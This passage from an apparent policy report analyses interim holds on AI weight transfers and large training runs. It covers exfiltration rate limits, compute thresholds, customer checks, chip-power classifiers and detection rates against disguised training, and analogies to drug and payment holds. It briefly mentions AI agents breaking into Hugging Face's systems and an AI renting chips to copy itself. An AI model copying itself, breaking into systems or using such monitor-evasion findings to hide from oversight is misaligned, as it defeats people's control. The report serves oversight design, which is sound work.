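The recipient knows the most about its own security, and the developer knows what its contract allows it to inspect. An outside auditor can check the recipient's security with more independence but may take weeks. Network operators and customs officers can see almost nothing of that security.

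Poor security is probably much more common than bad intent. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days to comply with most requirements, but a year to meet the security standards for stored weights. A new data centre or an emergency backup site may fail a security check because the work is unfinished. In that case, the examiners can release the transfer once the recipient has fixed the weakness.

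### Whether the transfer is out of the ordinary

Most companies transfer data in regular patterns. Backups run at set hours and go to the same few places, and particular employees approve new destinations. Monitoring software can learn these patterns and flag a large file sent at an unusual time, to an unfamiliar address, or from the account of someone who has never sent weights before.

The developer can most easily spot an unexpected transfer of weights, because it knows which transfers it planned. A cloud company can see how much data leaves a customer's storage and where it goes, but it often doesn't know why.

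A rule that flagged transfers by volume alone would mostly flag product launches. A developer that installs a one-terabyte model in 20 data centres sends 20 terabytes in a day or two, while a thief needs to send only one. Moving to a new cloud company or recovering from a failed data centre also produces a burst of traffic to unfamiliar addresses. An unapproved destination is therefore a better signal than an unusual amount of data, as long as the developer keeps its list of approved destinations up to date.

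People who know what triggers a flag can try to make a transfer seem routine or avoid the monitored network. An insider with the authority to approve transfers may not trigger a flag. The absence of a flag is therefore only weak evidence that no weights have left, and a developer also needs to limit how many people can access the weights.

### How long a transfer takes

The time needed to send a model is

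seconds = 8 × number of weights × bytes per weight ÷ connection speed in bits per second

The 8 converts bytes to bits. A one-terabyte model takes 13 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, the speed of a modest office connection.

| Connection speed | Half a terabyte | One terabyte | Two terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 7 minutes | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
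| 1 gigabit per second | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 11 hours | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |

These times assume that the sender has the whole connection and loses nothing to errors, so real transfers would be somewhat slower. Even so, an official who needs a day to review a flag and sign an order would be too late in most of these cases. At the highest speed, three-quarters of a one-terabyte file gets through in ten minutes. Cutting the connection at that point is still worthwhile if the recipient never gets the rest, because three-quarters of the weights do not normally make a working model.

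Officials can gain time by requiring advance notice of transfers. According to AGORA, companies using a licence exception to export certain less powerful chips to China had to notify the Commerce Department at least 25 days beforehand and state whether the chips would go into a computing cluster and who would use it. A developer could give similar notice before sending weights to a new recipient. Routine transfers between approved sites could be exempt, since otherwise developers would have to give notice of every backup.

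A thief will not give notice, so the delay on unannounced transfers has to be automatic. The storage system can refuse to send weights to a new destination until a fixed time has passed or a second person approves the transfer. Another method is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At a limit of 46 megabits per second, a one-terabyte transfer would take about two days.

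Some developers already use such limits. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for its most capable model in May 2025, it announced that it had set preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems where it keeps weights. The limits rely on weights being much larger than a model's answers. At six kilobytes each, about 167 million answers would add up to one terabyte.

A speed limit also slows legitimate transfers. If 20 data centres were waiting for the new model and all the copies had to pass through the same 46-megabit limit, the launch would take about 40 days. The developer would need to grant itself exemptions, and each exemption could allow a wrongful transfer. Exemptions would also be a convenient place to apply a hold, because an official could order the developer not to lift the limit for a flagged recipient, and the limit would keep the file from leaving quickly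 in the meantime.

### Open release

All of this assumes a particular recipient whose ownership and security can be checked. There is no such recipient when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can download them. A hold on the weights themselves must therefore come before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control once they publish, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

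The AI Diffusion Rule deliberately left this gap. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil would apparently have needed none to publish them to the world. This seems the wrong way round for preventing dangerous transfers, since publication reaches every recipient the rule was meant to exclude. But the exemption also protects much useful work, because researchers and small companies can study and adapt open models without asking anyone's permission. Both considerations favour a narrow flag, perhaps for the planned release of a model that is clearly more capable than any public model in some dangerous respect.

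The developer knows about a planned release first, and may announce it. A site that hosts open models could delay publishing the upload, but the developer could publish somewhere else. So a hold on open release would probably depend on requiring developers to notify the authorities a fixed number of days ahead. Even a successful hold might achieve little if a competitor were about to publish a similar model.

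Holding an open release would also raise a free speech question that holding a private transfer may not. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance, and a hold on an open release would be such an order if weights are speech.

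## Which training runs would be flagged

Officials have far more time to notice and ask questions about a large training run than about a weight transfer. Someone might flag a run because of its size, who is paying for the chips, or how the chips behave during training. Each signal misses some dangerous runs, and outsiders may see very little of a run if the developer uses its own chips.

### Counting operations

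The simplest flag is a threshold in operations. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended this measure because compute providers already bill customers by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. The time a run takes to reach a threshold is

days = threshold ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × 86,400)

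This calculation assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. A cluster of 100,000 chips then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds. At 86,400 seconds a day, that is about 29 days.

| Chips | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations | Length of a 14-day review compared with the run |
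|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 145 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 58 | 24% |
| 100,000 | 29 | 48% |
| 200,000 | 14 | 97% |
| 500,000 | 6 | More than twice as long |

A 14-day hold would therefore make a run on 100,000 chips about 50% longer. If officials let the training continue during their review, the run would be about half finished when they decided, or almost finished if it used 200,000 chips.

The flag has to depend on a run's planned or projected size, because a flag raised only when the run passes 10²⁶ operations comes too late. A run planned at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations is 83% complete by then, and the latest checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. The developer could declare the planned size when it reserves the chips. A provider that sees 100,000 chips working on one job can also project the run's size after a day, when it has reached only 3.5% of the threshold.

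The provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but has only a rough idea of how efficiently the customer used them. At the assumed speed, 10²⁶ operations take 69 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 20% to 50% of their peak speed, the same number of chip-hours would correspond to between 5 × 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. The provider can therefore identify the largest runs, but can't determine whether a run was just over the threshold.

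A training run's size is also a poor measure of its danger. One company could use 10²⁶ operations to train a translation model, while another further trains a capable existing model to break into computers. If the second job needed a hundredth as many operations, 1,000 chips could finish it in 29 days without coming near the threshold. A customer can also split its work among several providers, each of which sees only its own share, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate with one another and with the government.

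### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding better training methods, so developers need fewer operations to reach the same level of ability. If the number of operations halved every year (a rate chosen for illustration), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and 100,000 chips could train it in under four days. The run would fall below a threshold still set at 10²⁶, and a provider that noticed it anyway would have little time to act.

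If the threshold stays the same, it would also catch more and more runs that worry nobody, because chips get faster and companies use more of them. Egan and Heim estimate that training compute grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and 2023. Lowering the threshold would catch dangerous runs that need less compute, but also many more harmless ones. Raising it, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed when public models improved, would spare harmless runs but miss more dangerous ones.

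Egan and Heim wanted the government to reassess the size threshold periodically with industry, taking account of training efficiency and wider changes in society. That would help, but no threshold can separate dangerous runs from harmless ones of the same size. It is better for deciding which developers to ask for more information than which ones to stop.

### Checking the customer

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out AI chips to establish the identity of customers using more than the threshold amount of compute, as banks have long had to do under "know your customer" rules. At the time, American cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting their most advanced chips. Under the proposal, they would collect identifying information, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government.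 The government could also require them to deny access to particular customers. The Commerce Department would run the scheme.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would cost American cloud companies business and encourage China to concentrate on its own chips. They also saw an advantage in renting chips over selling them, because a provider can cut off a remote customer at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip after export. The provider's ability to cut off access also makes it practical to put a hold on a rented training run.

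A provider might flag a newly formed company with no staff that reserves 50,000 chips, or a customer that refuses to say who owns it. The provider might also ask who the customer is training the model for, since the company that signs the contract may be working for another. Any of these circumstances can have an innocent explanation. A new company may have just raised a lot of money, and a well-funded developer may want to hide its plans from competitors.

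Customer checks help much less with well-known developers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, whoever supplied the chips presumably knew who the customer was, so an identity check would not have raised an alarm. Egan and Heim also mention the stranger possibility that an AI system rents chips to copy itself. They propose that providers confirm each customer is a legitimate legal entity, but this would not catch a system that had found a real company to act for it.

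### Watching how the chips behave

According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can probably distinguish large-scale training from inference (using a finished model to answer requests) without reading a customer's code or data.

Training a model and answering users' requests tend to leave different traces. In training, thousands of chips work in step and repeatedly exchange results, so their power use and network traffic rise and fall together. The system also writes large files to storage whenever it saves a checkpoint. Chips that answer requests work more independently, and their load usually depends on the time of day when users are active. The patterns can overlap, so a provider will sometimes mistake one kind of work for the other.

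Chip behaviour is most useful as a flag when it contradicts what the customer declared. If a customer rents chips to run a chatbot but the chips behave like a training cluster, the provider has good reason to ask why. The same applies when a run uses three times the planned number of chips. The explanation may be innocent, because plans change and some scientific simulations also keep thousands of chips working in step.

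These records do not show what a model is for. A model that predicts the weather and one that designs viruses could produce much the same pattern of power use and traffic. Heim and colleagues list finding measurable signs of actual threats as an unsolved problem. They hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove things about their work, such as that they ran a particular safety test, without revealing their data, but this needs more research.

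They also proposed that providers protect models from theft, keep records of compute use, verify what customers report, and enforce the rules. They compared these roles to the duties of airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. A provider might cut off a developer that lacked a required licence, or disable an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm. Disabling the system is closer to an interim hold, because the provider could act on what it saw the system doing before anyone had established who was at fault.

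### What became of the proposals

The United States has not adopted either scheme in full, but Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was a partial step. According to Heim and colleagues, it called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and tell the government when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the records to domestic customers working at the same scale.

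The Commerce Department published a draft rule for cloud providers in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later, before Commerce had finalized the rule. The revocation is probably the main reason the rule stalled.

Commerce had also been considering export controls. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) reported that it had asked for comments on how to treat cloud computing used to train AI. In May 2025 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that supplying chips to a cloud company might require a licence if the company used them to train models for clients based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More 'High Probability'-Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that the concern was weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. A foreign company that trained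 models with such uses could be added to the Entity List even if it had broken no rule. Like a hold, an Entity List restriction can therefore come before any finding of wrongdoing, but it does not lapse after a few days.

In January 2026 the US government attached customer checks to some chip sales. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, which officials had previously refused by default. To qualify, an applicant had to list remote users from eight places, including China and Russia, and certify that the buyer would screen out unauthorised remote users.

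Officials were more cautious about interrupting data centres already in operation. BIS (2026) said that its guidance of 31 May 2026 did not, "until further notice", require "bona fide operators" that were otherwise following the export rules to stop using their chips. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance did not define "bona fide operator".

### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further, but it still controls chips and their users instead of training runs. Under its main requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These are companies with their headquarters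 or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An exporter counts as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, or five racks of a newer Nvidia system, exceed the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, 758 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore flags Chinese customers far too small to complete a training run of that size in a month. But it does not cover data centres in the United States, so an American developer could use 100,000 chips in Texas without being flagged.

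Chips in separate data centres count together if the sites pool their resources. Holland & Knight explain that the rule also applies where an exporter has reason to know that a customer from an unrestricted country is training models for a company from a restricted one. A Chinese developer could therefore trigger the licence requirement by hiring a Singaporean company to train its model in Malaysia, even if its own staff never logged in.

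Commerce also maintains that a 2023 control already applied when a company from a restricted country remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s meets that older test but falls below the new threshold. One that rents 5,000 of 50,000 H100s exceeds the new threshold but doesn't meet the older test, because it uses only a tenth of the data centre. National Law Review objects that Commerce is in effect applying its reading of the older control retroactively, since many companies had understood such renting to be lawful.

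If a foreign data centre cannot or will not show how it checks its customers, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before going ahead. Some honest operators may struggle to comply at first. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to the information they need.

If a data centre begins using chips already delivered to it for a restricted customer above the threshold, the rule treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission. Data centres that already served such customers have until about 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this provision applies to data centres providing "significant" computing power,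 a term the rule does not specifically define. Systems used only to recommend products or content are excluded if the exporter reports the arrangement.

| | Egan and Heim | Heim and colleagues | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Compute providers | Compute providers, including those inside AI companies | Chip exporters and foreign data centres |
| Measure of size | Total operations, revised periodically | Compute used by a customer's work | Computing capacity available to restricted companies |
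| Which customers | Those above the threshold | Foreign and domestic developers at the frontier | Companies from Macau and arms-embargoed countries |
| What can stop the work | Denial of access | Denial of access after a violation | Lack of a licence |

The rule's closest equivalent to an interim hold is the is-informed letter, which Commerce can send when it sees an unacceptable risk that specified chips will go to the restricted use. Since a change of use counts as a transfer, such a letter might stop a data centre from taking on a suspicious customer. It is less clear that Commerce could use one to interrupt a run already under way. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licences for existing services would lift.

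Even if a letter could interrupt a run, the stop would have no fixed end, because the company would have to wait for a licence.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Commerce had previously advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would change this by extending export controls to the remote use of chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22. It has not become law, and it will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

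WilmerHale sees the bill as a reason to doubt the November rule. BIS had supported the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers, and then went ahead with the rule without them. BIS's answer, in a passage of the rule quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), is that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls". This is fairly convincing for a condition attached to chips when they are sold. It is weaker for a foreign company that already has the chips and only rents out time on them, which is when a hold on a training run would be most useful.

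### Megaspeed and the length of a suspicion

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based data-centre company with facilities in Malaysia. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies and that US authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the company calls its business "legitimate and lawful" and says it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

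The Commerce and Justice Departments gave a timeline in a joint statement in November 2026. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singaporean law enforcement also inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its then chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In their statement, the departments still referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

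Nvidia's listing resembled a hold in that it stopped further sales before anyone had made a finding. But it apparently had no end date, and it left Megaspeed with the chips it already had, so a customer could have continued training on them.

Stopping Megaspeed's customers for the whole investigation would have been hard to justify. The inquiry has lasted about two years, and the suspicion, as far as the departments have described it, concerned where chips had gone, not whether a particular model was dangerous. A hold of a few days around the inspection would have been easier to defend. Inspectors can count servers and compare them with sales records fairly quickly, and a hold could prevent anyone from moving equipment in the meantime. But if the hold also shut down the chips, customers who weren't under suspicion would lose their computing power.

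Officials may also not act on a flag for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The Korea Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

### Developers that own their chips

When a developer trains a model on its own chips, no outside compute provider sees the run. This is a large gap because, as Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the most advanced AI research was taking place at or with the companies that run the largest data centres. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover in-house computing. Egan and Heim suggested only that it might be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their own computing use, and said the question needed further study.

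Outsiders can still see some signs of a large training run. Chip makers know who bought their chips, and large clusters use a lot of electricity. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. BIS guidance from May 2025 encouraged exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 7,000 chips on the same assumption. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

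These records show where a large run could take place, but not whether one is under way. The same cluster might spend a month training a new model or answering users' questions, and an official could not reliably tell which from the electricity bill. A hold on in-house training would depend mostly on the developer giving notice before the training starts. The notice could state the planned number of operations, the location of the chips and the results of dangerous-capability tests on the previous model. An auditor with access to the cluster's logs could then check whether the run matched the notice. A large discrepancy would be a reason to stop and ask the developer about it, even if the explanation proved innocent.

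## How often the flags would be wrong

A screening system can classify nearly every event correctly and still be wrong about most of the events it flags. This happens when the harm is rare, as dangerous weight transfers and training runs presumably are.

### Why a rare harm makes most flags false

Suppose a screen examines 10,000 events in a year, of which 10 are harmful. (These figures are invented.) It flags 90% of the harmful events and 1% of the rest, which produces 9 true flags and about 100 false ones. The screen classifies about 99% of all events correctly, but its precision, the share of flagged events that are harmful, is only about 8%.

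The general formula is

precision = b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of all screened events that are harmful), s is the share of harmful events that the screen flags, and f is the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake.

In a second review, someone could check who owns the recipient or ask the developer for its records. If this review keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, about 8 true and 5 false flags remain, and the precision rises to about 62%. But 2 of the 10 harmful events get through, one missed at each stage. The 5% figure also depends on the reviewer having new evidence. Someone who looks again at the same traffic log will probably repeat the screen's mistakes.

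| Share of events that are harmful | Precision of the first flag | Precision after the second review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1.6% |

Under the expected-cost rule and its invented figures, a hold is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 0.2% for a weight transfer or 12% for a training run. If one event in 1,000 is harmful, the first flag is therefore enough to justify holding a transfer, but holding a training run also requires the second review.

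It is better to hold flagged transfers first and review them during the hold. Holding all 109 would cost about $1 billion in delays to harmless transfers and avert about $45 billion of harm. Waiting for the second review before holding any would save $950 million, but it would also let through almost one more dangerous transfer, which would do $4.5 billion of harm. For training runs, holding on the first flag would cost $7 billion and avert only $4.5 billion of harm, while reviewing first would cost $350 million and still avert about $4 billion.

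The transfer result holds as long as at least about one transfer in 45,000 is harmful. The training result is less secure because, if one run in 10,000 is harmful, the precision after both checks is 14%, barely above the threshold. Nobody knows the true base rate for either activity.

### Measured accuracy in telling training from other work

No one seems to have published an error rate for real holds on AI activity, or for flags on weight transfers. Researchers have measured how well power readings and similar signals reveal that a chip is training a model, which is a narrower question.

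Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and a few other readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, using up to eight chips at a time. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a program that sorts runs by these readings, recognised 98.9% of the training and mistook 3.06% of the other work for training.

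Of the runs flagged as training, 97.4% were training, but training made up 62% of all the runs. If only one monitored workload in 1,000 were hidden training, the same error rates would mean that about 3% of flags were correct.

Whoever controls a chip's software may be able to fake its readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, the largest with 21 billion weights, and 25 other workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

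Both teams also tested their classifiers against operators who were trying to hide their training. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, an improved version detected only 43% to 87% of the disguised work. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected 48% to 88% of training under the most effective of four disguises. It detected at least 98% once they added a rule aimed at that disguise, but a regulator could add such a rule only after learning of the disguise.

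The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If that slowdown held at much larger scale, a 29-day run would take 40 to 94 days, which would give officials more time to notice it.

These accuracies may not hold for other workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on recordings of a much smaller model. The version trained to resist disguises labelled all of the model's prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, as training. The ordinary version made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. An inspector could not have told from either version which result to expect. The first version could have continuously flagged an honest company whose chips spent the day processing prompts.

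In Kimpson's own method, the inspector records the chip's current while it does the work the operator has declared, and later flags any current that looks different. On one chip, this detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training. Ordinary non-AI computing kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions but does not by itself establish a violation.

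The monitor can also miss real training. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording the supposedly innocent work, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm later. Inspectors would have to test the monitor regularly with work that they know to be training.

### From one chip to a data centre

A large training run is easier to see in one respect, because its chips work in step and make the whole building's power use rise and fall about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this pattern and a meter that could follow it. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training while raising a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods.

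At a 1% false-alarm rate, an innocent data centre would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a whole day and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. At that rate, they caught 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result. If inspectors monitored 500 innocent data centres this way and started afresh each day, they would get a false alarm about every two days.

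All of these results come from simulations, because the owners of large data centres keep their power measurements private. Some legitimate activity also has a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only read prompts, large batches of model evaluations, and the chips' own power management. A real data centre with a lot of such activity could have a much higher false-alarm rate than the simulations show.

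Power readings are also poor evidence of a run's size. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power alone puts only a weak limit on how many operations an uncooperative operator could have carried out, because the energy needed per operation varies so much. Inspectors could narrow the estimate by re-running the declared work. Without such information, a power meter might show that a large run was under way, but not reliably whether it had crossed 10²⁶ operations.

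Network traffic is a plausible signal, but there seem to be no comparable measurements of its accuracy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that new methods of training across distant sites may make training traffic harder to distinguish from inference traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, still only a design, that would record a digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the operator could later show that its declared work accounted for the traffic.

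None of these measurements comes from a frontier training run, and they all concern whether training is taking place, not whether it is dangerous. Suppose 60% of alarms reveal undeclared training, and one undeclared run in ten is dangerous. The chance of danger after an alarm is then 6%, half the 12% threshold for a training hold. Even with a good detector of hidden training, officials would need some other reason to think the run harmful.

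### Clinical holds on drug trials

Other fields have used holds long enough to produce statistics. Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it files an Investigational New Drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Federal regulations define a clinical hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running (Title 21, section 312.42, quoted in *SOPP 8201*, a manual for FDA staff).

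One reason the FDA can put a first-stage trial on hold is an unreasonable and significant risk to the participants, according to Lumanity's *Five Reasons Why Development Programs Fail Pre-IND*. The FDA can therefore act on a risk before anyone has been hurt, and without accusing the company of anything. It reviews a new application in the first 30 days. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) says that the director of the responsible division usually orders the hold and that a detailed explanation follows within 30 days.

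During a hold, no new participants may receive the drug. Patients already taking it typically have to stop, although the FDA may let them continue if the likely benefits outweigh the risks. Once the company has answered the FDA's concerns and asked in writing for the hold to end, the agency must reply within 30 days, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). The hold has no fixed end date, but an application on hold for more than a year may become inactive.

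In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial applications and placed 125 (8.9%) on hold within 30 days. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. Chemistry and manufacturing problems were the most common reasons for a hold, ahead of clinical problems and animal toxicology. Companies could have avoided many of the holds by following the published guidelines.

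If a company changes how it makes a drug and the FDA then lets the trial begin, the hold may have done what it was meant to do, so it doesn't follow that the FDA was wrong in more than half of these cases. Similarly, a hold on a weight transfer may have served its purpose if officials released the transfer after the recipient improved its security.

Some holds may still have been unnecessary. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* describes a March 2023 letter in which two members of Congress worried about a reported increase in holds on cell and gene therapies and suggested that discussions with companies might have settled some of them. Figures that Pink Sheet obtained from the FDA showed that such holds fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. The figures contradict the reported increase, but the members could still be right about the discussions, because a lower total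 doesn't show that each hold was necessary.

### The UK's holds on suspicious payments

In Britain, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead. The request is called a Defence Against Money Laundering, because consent protects the bank from a money-laundering charge. The bank suspends the transaction while it waits for an answer and avoids telling the customer, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Since January 2023, banks have not needed to make these requests when operating accounts for amounts below £1,000.

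Clifford Chance's *NCA Annual Report Highlights Key SAR and DAML Trends for 2023-2024* (2025) describes an initial notice period of seven days. If the agency refuses consent, investigators automatically get another 31 days. After that, they need a court's approval to extend the period, 31 days at a time, to a maximum of 186 days. The Paypers reports that applications for these extensions doubled to 151 in 2024–25. Investigators can also seek an account freezing order in the meantime, which keeps the money in place for longer.

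The later figures in the table come from the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), except the decision time, which comes from CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for consent | 57,081 | 57,666 |
| Average time to a decision | 3.11 days | 2.8 days |
| Freezing orders, forfeitures and restraints | 1,785 | 2,048 |
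| Those orders as a share of requests | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Money kept from suspects | £240.1 million | £382.6 million |

About 96% of requests therefore led to no such order. That would be a terrible rate for a criminal trial, but the requests are only a first flag, and most of the delays are short. The agency uses those few days to decide which payments to stop for longer. This is close to what the invented example supports for weight transfers, with a brief hold on weak evidence and a long one only after a second review.

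In 2023–24 the agency refused 2,881 requests, or 5% of the total. It later granted 906 of them after investigators took no immediate action against the money. The 1,785 orders equal 62% of the refusals, but that percentage doesn't reliably show how often the second review was right, because one refusal might lead to several orders. Clifford Chance also points out that the annual report does not clearly define a refusal. The law firm assumes that refusals include requests that lacked enough information.

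The agency had reversed only 72 refusals the previous year, and the share of refusals that ended in release rose from 4% to 31%. Officials probably didn't suddenly become that much less accurate. Clifford Chance attributes the change to investigators' greater use of the extra 31 days to look into cases, some of which presumably led to no further action. When an authority becomes more willing to investigate uncertain cases, more of its holds will end in release, even if each hold was reasonable at the time.

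Refusals may have risen because banks were sending better reports, as the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* concludes, or because officials were refusing more readily. The 1,804 refusals in cases that police were not already investigating are consistent with the first explanation, but the jump in later releases fits the second at least as well.

How often flags are wrong also depends on the penalties for failing to report. A 2024 court decision confirmed a broad definition of criminal property, and Clifford Chance expects companies to file more "defensive" reports as a result, mainly to protect themselves. A compute provider would have the same reason to report too much if it faced a penalty for missing a dangerous training run but none for reporting a harmless one.

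### What these systems can teach about AI

In both systems, a release may mean that the examiners found the suspicion was mistaken, that the company fixed the problem, or that the authority ran out of time or evidence. A release can also be a mistake, as when money laundering goes ahead because investigators could not prove anything before the last extension expired.

A hold can be justified even when officials expect it to end in release. If 8% of flagged transfers are dangerous, examiners who made no mistakes would release the other 92%. Nearly all the people delayed would be innocent, but the holds would still be justified because, under the invented figures, stopping the 8% is worth the delay to the rest. A longer restriction would not prove guilt either, since a freezing order requires less evidence than some of the alternatives.

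The drug figures are hard to apply to AI because the FDA sees every application, including the results of animal tests, before the trial begins, and companies have a strong incentive to cooperate. No one receives comparable information about every large training run. The 8.9% hold rate depends on how well companies prepare their applications and how strict the FDA is, so it can't be used to estimate how many AI projects are dangerous.

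Payments also differ because the authorities receive tens of thousands of requests a year and can often trace the money, so they have many chances to learn which suspicions are worth pursuing. A bank can also return frozen money to an innocent customer, and the delay is usually the only loss. Payment holds are therefore a useful model for organising the review, but their 3.6% rate of orders is almost no guide to the likely precision of an AI flag.

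### Too few cases to learn from

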